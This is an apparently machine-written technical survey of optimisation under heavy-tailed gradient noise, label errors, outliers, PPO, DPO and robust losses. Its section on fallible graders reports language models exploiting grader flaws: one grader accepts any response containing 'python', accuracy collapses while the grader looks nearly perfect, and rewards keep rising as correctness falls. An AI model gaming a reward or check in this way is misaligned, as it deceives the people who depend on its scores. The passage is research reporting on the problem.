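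The main experiments on word frequency measured slow learning rather than gradient noise. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and sorted the words by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

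They then reproduced the effect with images instead of text. They added roughly 10,000 classes of five images each to the ten classes of MNIST, which have about 5,000 images each. They made the new images by copying existing ones and adding a small barcode in a corner. Half of the images now belonged to rare classes. Adam learned both the common and the rare classes, while gradient descent learned the common ones and made almost no progress on the rare ones, even with the full data set in every step.

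A simplified model explains the result. Each class k has its own weight and the same simple loss, multiplied by the class's frequency πₖ. Gradient descent multiplies the error on class k by 1 − ηπₖ at each step. The most common class limits the learning rate η, because too large a rate makes its weight diverge. With η = 1/π₁ and Zipf frequencies, the factor is 1 − 1/k. Gradient descent therefore learns the most common class in one step but needs about 690 steps to halve the error on the thousandth most common.

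Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so class frequency does not affect its speed. However, with a fixed step size it can oscillate around the minimum.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a model that predicts each word from the one before it, again without gradient noise. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k. The number of steps that gradient descent needs for an accurate solution then grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size, while the number for sign descent grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size. But if the frequencies fall as 1/k², gradient descent needs no more steps for a large vocabulary than for a small one, and sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

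Class imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues point out that gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast if the inputs of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so that learning one example hardly affects the others.

### Unequal gradients across weights and layers

Differences in class frequency also make some weights' gradients much larger than others'. Kunstner and colleagues examined a linear classifier with one row of weights per class. During training with Adam, the rows for more common classes came to have larger gradients, and the loss had higher curvature along those rows. Once the classifier recognises a class, it gives that class an appreciable probability mainly on the class's own examples. Those examples then dominate the row's gradient, which is larger for a common class because it has more of them. The last layers of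 deep networks showed the same pattern.

If the gradient in row k is proportional to 1/k, the number of rows whose gradient exceeds x is proportional to 1/x. A single gradient with no noise therefore gives a power law with a tail index of 1. If the rows' noise levels differ in the same way, pooling the weights gives the misleadingly low tail indices described earlier.

Depth also makes gradient sizes differ between examples. The gradient for an early layer includes a factor from each later layer, and these factors depend on the example. Suppose there are 20 factors, and each independently doubles or halves the gradient with equal probability. About one gradient in 48 is then at least 1,024 times the median size. The logarithm of the product is a sum of 20 random terms, so it is roughly Gaussian. The product is therefore roughly lognormal, which is heavy-tailed only in the looser sense.

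Hodgkinson and Mahoney suggest that gradient noise at fixed weights may be lognormal. The product over layers exists before training starts, unlike the repeated multiplication of weights over many steps, so it could contribute to measurements made on untrained networks. They also note that other researchers found very different tail exponents in different layers, which is a reason not to describe a whole network with one exponent.

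### Do the jumps help SGD leave narrow minima?

Şimşekli and colleagues suggest that jumps carry SGD out of narrow valleys of the loss. This matters because many researchers believe that networks do better on new data when training ends in a wide, flat valley.

With Gaussian noise of constant strength, SGD leaves a valley through a series of small steps that happen to go uphill, and the expected time to escape grows exponentially with the height it must climb. With noise of tail index α below 2, a single jump can carry it out, so the escape time depends on the valley's width instead of its height. The chance of a jump longer than R, the distance to the edge of the valley, is proportional to R^(−α), so the expected escape time is proportional to R^α. At α = 1.5, SGD would stay eight times as long in a valley four times as wide.

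Random multiplication gives a similar rule without heavy-tailed data. In *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025) studied the recursion that describes SGD on a quadratic loss. They proved that the mean time for the weights to get further than R from the origin grows roughly as R^α for large R, where α is the tail index of the weights. A quadratic loss is a single valley with no edge, so the result describes large excursions inside one valley and can only suggest how SGD moves between valleys.

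Hodgkinson and Mahoney simulated a loss in one dimension with many valleys, the widest of them at zero. They started in another valley and took a million steps of gradient descent with three kinds of noise:

- Gaussian noise added to the gradient
- Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom added to the gradient
- noise that multiplied the gradient, plus a little added Gaussian noise

Both the Student-t noise and the multiplicative noise made it easy for the weight to jump between valleys. Multiplicative noise also kept the weight close to the valley bottoms between jumps, whereas strong added noise scattered it widely. The Student-t noise had finite variance, so jumping between valleys does not require infinite variance.

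The jump argument has several weaknesses as an account of real training. It assumes that α is constant throughout training, and usually that the noise is equally strong in every direction. It also relies on infinite variance, for which the evidence in image classifiers is weak. With a finite data set, the length of a single SGD step is at most η times the largest gradient of any example at the current weights, so SGD cannot leave a wide enough valley in one jump.

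Heavy tails may not be needed to explain why training favours flat minima. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Xie and others in which noise that varies in strength between directions also favours flat minima. Hodgkinson and Mahoney observe that models tend to do better on new data when trained with small batches or other settings that make tails heavier. This is a correlation, and batch size also changes the total amount of noise, so the heavier tails may not be the cause.

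Another test is to add heavy-tailed noise deliberately. Gong, Batista and Lafaye de Micheaux (2025), in *Adaptive Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add noise from a stable distribution early in training and gradually make it Gaussian. They report better results than plain SGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). This shows that added noise can help small image classifiers, but it doesn't show that the noise already present in SGD works the same way.

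The theory behind their method is also inconsistent. Their formula for the escape time grows exponentially with the height of the valley's edge, which contradicts the argument that only width matters. They say sharp regions need heavier-tailed noise, but their update rule raises α as sharpness grows, which makes the tails lighter.

### Does noise explain Adam's lead over SGD?

Zhang and colleagues proposed that heavy-tailed noise harms SGD, and that Adam does better because it limits the effect of extreme gradients. Adam's advantage over SGD is largest on language models, where the noise is also heaviest-tailed. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as batches grow and disappear when every step uses the whole data set.

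The full-batch comparison mentioned earlier tested this prediction. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, ran it on five tasks: image classification on MNIST and CIFAR-10, language modelling with transformers on news text and Wikipedia, and fine-tuning a compact relative of BERT to answer questions. They raised the batch size roughly fourfold at a time and finally used the full data set, dropping at most 0.5% of it to keep the batches equal in size. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and batch size, and ran everything with and without momentum.

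On the language tasks, Adam's lead over SGD at a similar number of steps grew with batch size and was largest with the full data set. Larger batches reduce gradient noise, but beyond a certain size they left SGD's progress per step about the same, while Adam's kept improving. These trends were the same without dropout, which adds noise by randomly disabling parts of the network during training.

The results on the image tasks were less clear. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, larger batches helped SGD as much as they helped Adam. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues suspect this was due to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

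They tried simpler optimisers to find out what makes Adam effective without noise. Dividing the whole gradient by its length helped, but less than sign descent. With small batches, sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD, but with the full data set and momentum it closed most of the gap to Adam. Adam's advantage therefore seems to come largely from taking steps of about the same size for all weights, including those with small gradients, which is also necessary for learning rare words.

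This is strong evidence that Adam can beat SGD on transformers without any gradient noise. Heavy-tailed noise may still affect training at ordinary batch sizes, and Kunstner, Chen and colleagues explicitly leave that possibility open. Their full-batch runs were short because each step required so much computation, so the results may represent only the beginning of training. They used constant learning rates and compared the optimisers mainly by training loss.

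Their 2024 work on class imbalance supplied the explanation this test lacked, which is that rare classes slow gradient descent even without noise. They do not claim this is the only reason Adam outperforms gradient descent.

Yu and colleagues have since made a new argument that heavy-tailed noise explains why two sign-based optimisers, Lion and Muon, often train language models faster than AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. They prove that several sign-based optimisers, including these two, converge under heavy-tailed noise that grows with the gradient. As further support, they note that the advantage is smaller on image tasks, where the noise is lighter-tailed. But image data sets also usually have balanced classes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of noise from that of word frequency. Zhang and colleagues' original argument has the same problem.

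The proofs are compatible with sign descent's poor results at small batch sizes because they cover a version that uses momentum differently. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues took the sign of each minibatch gradient and then averaged the signs, whereas Yu and colleagues analyse a version that averages the gradients first and then takes the sign. Suppose a weight's gradient is −1 in nine batches out of ten and +20 in the tenth, when a rare word appears. The true mean is +1.1, but the average sign is −0.8, so averaging signs moves the weight the wrong way. Averaging enough gradients before taking the sign gives the right direction.

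## How wrong labels, estimated targets and outliers produce wrong updates

The heavy tails described so far come from correct data. Bad data also affect the weights through gradients, but these gradients are not always extreme. A wrong label gives an ordinary gradient early in training and an unusually large one later. A wrong measurement in regression can give a gradient of any size from the first step. When a model computes the targets, its errors may all be in the same direction without making any single gradient look unusual.

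### The gradient of a wrong label

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a score z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log π_y, where y is the recorded label. Substituting the softmax gives

loss = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is π_k. The first term adds −1 for the recorded class and nothing for the others. The gradient at the logits is therefore π minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a wrong label affects the weights only through this difference, which is multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights.

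Take three classes, with the true class first and a wrong label that names the second:

| Prediction π | Label | π minus one-hot label | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | right | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.82 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | wrong | (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) | 0.82 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | right | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.024 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | wrong | (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) | 1.39 |

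Before the network has learned anything, the right and wrong labels give gradients of the same length. Once it is confident and correct, the wrong label's gradient is about 57 times as long. If every example were at that stage and 1.7% of labels were wrong, the wrong labels would contribute as much total gradient length as all the right ones. With 10% wrong, they would contribute 86% of the total.

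Most of this change comes from the right labels, whose gradients shrink by a factor of 33, while those of the wrong labels grow by only 70%. In *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) attribute cross-entropy's weakness to its lack of an upper bound, since the loss goes to infinity as π_y approaches zero. They write the gradient with a factor of 1/π_y, which also goes to infinity. But the derivative of π_y contains a factor of π_y that cancels it, so the norm of the gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds √2.

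A correctly labelled example that the network gets badly wrong produces the same gradient as a mislabelled one. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how common each case is among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. All 66 classifiers in one comparison got the same 1,892 images wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were hard in the ordinary sense, with one correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised. Discarding all these images would remove about four correct labels for every six wrong ones. The classifiers had not trained on these images, so the shares could differ in training data.

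Liu and colleagues proved that wrong labels eventually dominate the updates even in a linear classifier. Their data form two Gaussian clusters, with somewhat fewer dimensions than examples, and a fixed share of the labels is random. Early in training, the difference between prediction and label is about the same size for every example. The correct labels determine the direction of the updates because they are in the majority, and accuracy improves even on the mislabelled examples. Then the differences shrink for correct labels and grow for wrong ones, and the classifier eventually reproduces every wrong label.

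### Random flips and patterned errors

Whether wrong labels also mislead a network with plenty of data depends on what the errors depend on. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, distinguish three types of label noise:

- Uniform (or symmetric) noise changes every label with the same probability and picks each wrong class equally often.
- Class-dependent (or asymmetric) noise depends on the true class, so a truck might become a car but never a frog.
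- Instance-dependent noise depends on the example too, so a blurred truck might be more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

If uniform noise flips 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem, then among many similar pictures of trucks, 60% still carry the label "truck" and about 4.4% carry each of the other labels. The average gradient over these pictures is π minus those shares, which is zero when π equals them. The best prediction is therefore 60% "truck" instead of 100%. "Truck" remains the most probable class at any flip rate below 90%; at 90%, all ten labels become equally common.

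With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, uniform label flips would therefore lower the classifier's confidence without changing the classes it predicts. They also add variance to the gradient, which larger batches reduce.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern can change which class the model predicts. If 60% of cats are labelled "dog", the average gradient for cats pushes the model towards "dog", and more data with the same errors makes that wrong answer more certain. This can happen in a small part of the data even when the overall error rate is low.

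Wei and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with plain cross-entropy and several types of label noise. With 20% uniform noise, it reached 86.7% accuracy on test images. Accuracy was only 78.3% with class-dependent noise, which changed 40% of the labels in five of the ten classes and so also 20% overall. With 40% instance-dependent noise, accuracy was 68.3%, lower than the 70.9% with 50% uniform noise.

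Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found patterned label errors in a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. They relabelled 3,878 pages that had been labelled "letter", 84% of them as memos. The collection also contains a recurring placeholder page, which reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" and is usually labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that they trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholder pages in the test set, including 11 with other labels.

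Once a network has learned such a convention, the gradient sizes in the three-class example are reversed. The usual wrong label now gives a gradient of 0.024, while a rare page with the right label gives 1.39. A defence that suppresses large gradients would then suppress the ones that could correct the network. For a similar reason, Larson and Leach did not rely on automatic error detection, which compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on those same labels.

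### Memorising a finite data set

If uniform flips do not change the best choice, their harm must come largely from the limited amount of data. A network sees the same examples many times, and real wrong labels stay fixed, so each one pushes the weights in the same direction on every pass. The errors would average out if new random flips were drawn for each pass.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that neural networks can memorise random labels. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, so the images no longer predicted the labels. A network with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images, but only about 10% on test images, which is chance. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. Neither experiment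 required changes to the training settings.

With partly random labels, the networks again fitted the training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So they were learning from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. Standard methods for reducing overfitting did not reliably prevent this memorisation. The ImageNet network still memorised about 90% of the random labels with such methods in use, although one of them, weight decay, stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

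Memorisation takes time, as the three-class example suggests. Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels and trained ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels. In a similar experiment with 20% uniform noise, *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) found that the network had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the data). According to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), networks first fit what many examples share and later what only a few have. They would therefore also be late to fit correct examples of a rare kind.

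*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled images and then fine-tuned them on different images. Training on the random labels sometimes helped the fine-tuning, because the networks had learned about the images themselves, and sometimes hurt it, because their later layers had become too specialised.

### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets. They used a model to flag suspicious labels and showed the flagged examples to five crowd workers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Because they did not check unflagged labels, their figures are lower bounds. More recent audits, in which people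 checked every example, found higher rates:

| Data set | Wrong labels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test images | at least 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, test images | at least 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet, validation images | at least 5.8% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet, validation images | 11.1% | Guo |
| RVL-CDIP, all pages | 10.5% | Larson and Leach |

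These rates depend on what counts as an error. Guo's figure of 11.1% comes from one relabelling of ImageNet. Another gives 15.7%, and the two agree about the original label's correctness for only 86% of the images. In RVL-CDIP, about half of the errors are pages that fit none of the 16 categories, so they have no correct label. RVL-CDIP's error rates also vary by category, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

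Northcutt and colleagues found that most label errors were systematic confusions, so experiments that add only uniform flips to clean data are a poor guide to how real errors affect training.

### Outliers in regression

For numerical targets, the usual loss is half the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction and y the recorded target. Its derivative with respect to the prediction is the error, ŷ − y, so an outlier's gradient is proportional to its distance from the prediction.

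In the earlier example of five length measurements, a model that predicts 6.29 gets gradients of a few hundredths from the correct readings and −56.8 from the one mistakenly recorded as 63.1. A model that predicts one constant for all five readings ends up predicting their mean, 17.65, where the outlier's gradient cancels the sum of the other four.

If measurement errors have power-law tails, the gradient at the output has the same tail index, even when the weights are fixed. Extreme inputs can have an even larger effect. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the gradient is a(aw − y), which grows as a² for large inputs a unless w is zero. If the inputs have a tail index of 3, their variance is finite, but their squares have a tail index of 1.5, so the gradient has infinite variance.

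### Targets that a model computes

Some kinds of training use a model's estimates in place of observed targets. *AdaTerm* (Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Matsubara, 2022) gives reinforcement learning, long-term prediction and distillation as examples.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A value network estimates V(s), the total future reward from situation s, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size, with γ slightly below 1. The total from s equals the next reward r plus γ times the total from the next situation s′. Training can therefore use r + γV(s′) as the target for V(s), and the difference between them is the temporal-difference error:

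δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the loss is half the squared error and the target is held fixed, the gradient with respect to V(s) is −δ. If V(s′) is too high by some amount, the target for V(s) is too high by γ times that amount. At γ = 0.99, an error shrinks by only 1% with each step back, so it takes 69 steps to halve.

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates a value Q for each action and uses the highest estimate in its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a). This makes the target too high on average even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0.

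The bias can build up, because later targets use the inflated values. With ten equally good actions and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is 1.54σ too high on average. If new errors of this size appear in every round of training, the bias B settles where

B = γ(B + 1.54σ)

At γ = 0.99 this gives a bias of about 152σ. That is close to a worst case, since actions usually differ in value, but it shows how small errors can add up. Larger batches do not remove the bias from a given set of estimates. Discarding extreme gradients does not remove it either, because the bias also affects ordinary targets.

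Distillation trains a student network to match a teacher's probabilities t instead of a one-hot label. The gradient at the student's logits is then π − t, where π is the student's probabilities. When the teacher is uncertain, this gradient pushes the student less strongly towards any one class than a one-hot label would. But the teacher's mistakes depend on the input, so they usually behave like patterned label noise, and training on more examples of the same kind reinforces them.

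In self-labelling, a network uses its own most probable class as the label. If the predicted probabilities are π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient update raises the first class's score whether or not that class is correct. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the network grows more confident, so a wrong self-assigned label never produces the large gradient that an ordinary wrong label does late in training.

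A language model can label its own work by answering a question many times and rewarding the most common answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of fallible graders, describes an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at first, although 92% of the rewards were correct. The rewards were more accurate because, when the majority was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and so rightly earned nothing. In another, longer experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

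*TRUER* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained by majority vote was asked for the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. It answered 3 in all 32 samples, but the correct answer is 1. When all samples give the same answer, they earn the same reward, so the rewards do not favour a different answer.

### Heavy tails in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two networks. The actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. For each action, the actor's gradient is a product of three factors:

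ratio × advantage × gradient of the action's log-probability

The advantage estimates how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. PPO takes several steps on the same batch of experience. The ratio is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, so it is 1 on the first step.

In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) examined these factors on eight simulated robot-control tasks. They measured kurtosis, the ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance, which rises when extreme values dominate. On first steps, the gradients became heavier-tailed as training went on. Dividing the gradients by the advantages removed this effect, so the heavy tails came from the advantages, mainly the negative ones. Garg and colleagues suggest that the critic overrates the actions concerned.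 If so, many of these extreme gradients are also wrong.

On later steps with the same batch, the ratios became heavy-tailed too. This can happen even when the actor's actions follow a Gaussian distribution. If the spread grows from σ₂ to σ₁ while the mean stays the same, the ratio has a tail index of

α = σ₁² / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

A 10% increase in spread gives α = 5.8, and a 50% increase gives α = 1.8, which makes the variance infinite. If the spread shrinks, the ratio has an upper limit.

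The evidence suggests but does not prove that these tails harm learning. Capping large negative advantages improved results on five of the eight tasks, but Garg and colleagues tuned the cap separately for each task, which could explain part of the gain. Taking more steps per batch made the ratios heavier-tailed and the results worse, but it also made the data more out of date. Kurtosis measured on a finite sample is always finite, so it cannot show that the variance is infinite.

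### Flipped preferences

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses, labelled to show which one a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) computes a margin m, which is positive when the model favours the labelled response more strongly than a reference model does. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its derivative with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m).

This loss is cross-entropy with two classes, so a flipped pair behaves like a wrong label. At the start m is 0, and correctly labelled and flipped pairs both get a weight of 0.5. Once the model's margin for the better response reaches 4, a correctly labelled pair gets a weight of 0.018 and a flipped one gets 0.982, about 55 times as much.

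Flipping 20% of labels at random leaves the better response ahead on average but limits the best margin to log 4, or about 1.4. Flips that follow a pattern can teach the model something false. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability depends on the prompt and the two responses. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests flips that depend on response length and make shorter responses look better. A model can fit those labels by writing shorter responses, without memorising any individual pair.

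### Fallible graders

Language models also learn from automatic graders, such as unit tests for code or programs that compare an answer with the correct one. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and the grader gives each response a reward of 0 or 1. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

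This calculation gives the most weight to rare results. If the grader accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. The large value is useful if the accepted response is correct and harmful if the grader missed a mistake. If all eight get the same reward, there is no gradient.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed grading errors that occur at random. They define J as the share of correct responses that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If p is the model's probability of a wrong response, s the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, p changes at the rate

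dp/dt = −η (J/s) p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, errors slow learning, but the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would without them. When J is zero the model drifts, and when J is negative it learns to give wrong answers. Experiments on Python tasks confirmed that the direction of learning changes at J = 0. Real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can still produce a worse final model.

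The effect of random errors has varied widely between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Good results on this test call for some caution, because a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points on it when trained with entirely random rewards. There is evidence that its training data included many of the questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards were ineffective on newly generated arithmetic problems.

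Errors that a model can learn to exploit do more harm. In one experiment in the survey, the grader wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. If few responses contain the word at first, J is close to 1 and the grader looks nearly perfect, but training makes the word more common. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise found that neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts the effect of systematic errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect the wrong responses a grader accepts, so finding them requires separate checks of correctness.

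Graders also reject correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) studied programming tasks, some with tests that rejected valid solutions. These tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups that produced a gradient. On 29 of them, removing the faulty checks let 31% of the previously rejected solutions pass. More than half of the gradient-producing groups on those 29 tasks contained at least one such solution, which training had made the model less likely to write.

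## Robust losses

Much of the harm described so far comes from examples that the network fits badly, because they produce the largest gradients. A robust loss gives these examples less weight without identifying which are wrong, so most robust losses reduce the weight of a rare correct example as much as that of a mislabelled one that the network fits equally badly. These losses are easiest to compare by the weight each gives an example's gradient, relative to the usual loss.

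### Losses for regression

Let r = ŷ − y be the error of a prediction. An example's influence is the derivative of its loss with respect to the prediction, which for squared error is r itself. Dividing the influence under another loss by r gives the weight of the example relative to squared error. Four common choices are:

- squared error, ½r², with influence r
- absolute error, |r|, with influence +1 or −1
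- Huber loss, which is ½r² up to |r| = δ and δ|r| − ½δ² beyond it, with influence r capped at ±δ
- Tukey's biweight, which is (c²/6)(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) up to |r| = c and constant beyond it, with influence r(1 − r²/c²)² up to c and zero beyond it

The influence of squared error, plotted against the error, is a straight line, so it grows without bound. The influence of absolute error is a step from −1 to +1. Huber's curve follows the straight line near zero and is flat beyond δ on either side. The biweight's curve at first rises almost as steeply as the line, then peaks at an error of about 0.45c and falls back to zero at c.

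| Error | Squared | Absolute | Huber, δ = 1 | Biweight, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the five length measurements with one reading of 63.1, squared error gives a fitted constant of 17.65. Absolute error gives 6.28, the Huber loss with δ = 0.1 gives 6.31, and the biweight with c = 0.5 gives 6.28. The Huber fit is slightly high because the bad reading still contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.1.

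The biweight ignores the bad reading, but its loss is not convex, so the result depends on the starting point. Gradient descent started at 17.65 would never move, because every reading is more than 0.5 away and has no influence. If it started at 63, it would settle on the bad reading. The Huber loss and absolute error are convex in the prediction, so they don't have this problem with a linear model.

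Holland and Ikeda (2017), in *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent*, illustrate the benefit of robust weighting with a two-parameter regression on 500 data points with lognormal errors. They weighted each example by ψ(r)/r, where ψ is an S-shaped function that levels off much like Huber's influence function. Ordinary gradient descent strayed far from the ideal path within ten steps in two of their four samples. With the weights, results over many samples were far better on average and varied less.

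The Huber loss limits the influence of the error but not that of the input. In the one-weight model from earlier sections, the gradient can therefore still grow in proportion to the input. Limiting the error can still be enough to restore a finite variance. When the inputs have a tail index of 3, the gradient has infinite variance under squared error, but under the Huber loss it has a tail index of 3 and so a finite variance.

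A robust loss can also change what the model learns from correct data. Suppose a reward is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Minimizing squared error gives a prediction of 1, the mean. Absolute error gives 0, the median, and the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 0.11. The large rewards are rare but correct, and an agent trained with either robust loss would undervalue the action that earns them.

### When uniform label noise leaves the minimiser unchanged

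In classification, the gradient with respect to the logits is bounded even under cross-entropy, so capping it helps less than in regression. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) looked instead for losses whose minimiser is the same with and without wrong labels.

Suppose there are K classes and uniform noise gives a share ρ of the examples a wrong label. Write L(k) for the loss that a given prediction would receive if the label were k. If the true class is y, the expected loss under noise is

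(1 − ρ) L(y) + (ρ/(K − 1)) × (sum of L(k) over the wrong classes)

Now assume that the losses over all K labels always add up to the same constant C, whatever the prediction. Ghosh and colleagues call such a loss symmetric. The sum over the wrong classes is then C − L(y), and the expected loss becomes

ρC/(K − 1) + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) L(y)

Averaging over all examples gives the same relation between the noisy risk and the clean risk, where the risk is the mean loss over unlimited data. The first term is the same for every network, and the factor in front of L(y) is positive as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K, so any network that minimises the clean risk also minimises the noisy one. With ten classes, the limit on ρ is again 90%.

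The absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label is 2 − 2π_y, where π_y is the predicted probability of the label y. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the errors for all K possible labels add up to 2K − 2 whatever the prediction, which makes absolute error symmetric. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With three classes, its losses add up to 3.30 for the prediction (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and to 9.23 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Uniform noise therefore raises the cross-entropy loss more for confident predictions. This is why, when 40% of truck labels are wrong, cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts 60% "truck", while absolute error is lowest at 100%.

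Squared error between probabilities and labels is not symmetric either, but its sum over the K possible labels stays between K − 1 and 2K − 2. In the experiments, its robustness was mostly between that of the other two losses.

The guarantee is weaker for patterned noise. When errors depend on the class, Ghosh and colleagues' proof requires that the clean risk can reach zero and that each class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. Labelling 60% of cats as "dog" breaks the second condition. They also cover noise whose rate varies between examples while the wrong classes remain equally likely. If the clean risk cannot reach zero, training on such noise can multiply that risk by up to 1/(1 − Kρ/(K − 1)), where ρ is now the highest rate for any example. With ten classes and ρ = 60%, the factor is 3.

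The theorem also doesn't rule out memorisation. On a finite training set, absolute error is zero when the network gives every recorded label a probability of 100%, including the wrong ones. A network large enough to memorise the labels can reach that minimum. Ghosh and colleagues prove a result for finite samples, but it assumes a model of limited capacity. If a very large network resists wrong labels under absolute error, the way training proceeds must be part of the reason.

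Ghosh and colleagues used fairly small networks with dropout in their experiments. On MNIST, with 60% of labels flipped uniformly, the network reached 98.0% accuracy with absolute error and 58.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 53.3% and 30.8%, although both losses had given 78.1% on clean labels. They also warned that training with absolute error would be slow because its gradient can quickly become very small.

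### Generalised cross-entropy and underfitting

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses between cross-entropy and absolute error:

(1 − π_y^q)/q, with q above 0 and at most 1

As q approaches zero, this becomes −log π_y, which is cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − π_y, or half the absolute error. The derivative with respect to π_y is −π_y^(q−1), compared with −1/π_y for cross-entropy. The gradient is therefore that of cross-entropy multiplied by π_y^q:

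| π_y | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Absolute error, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.001 |

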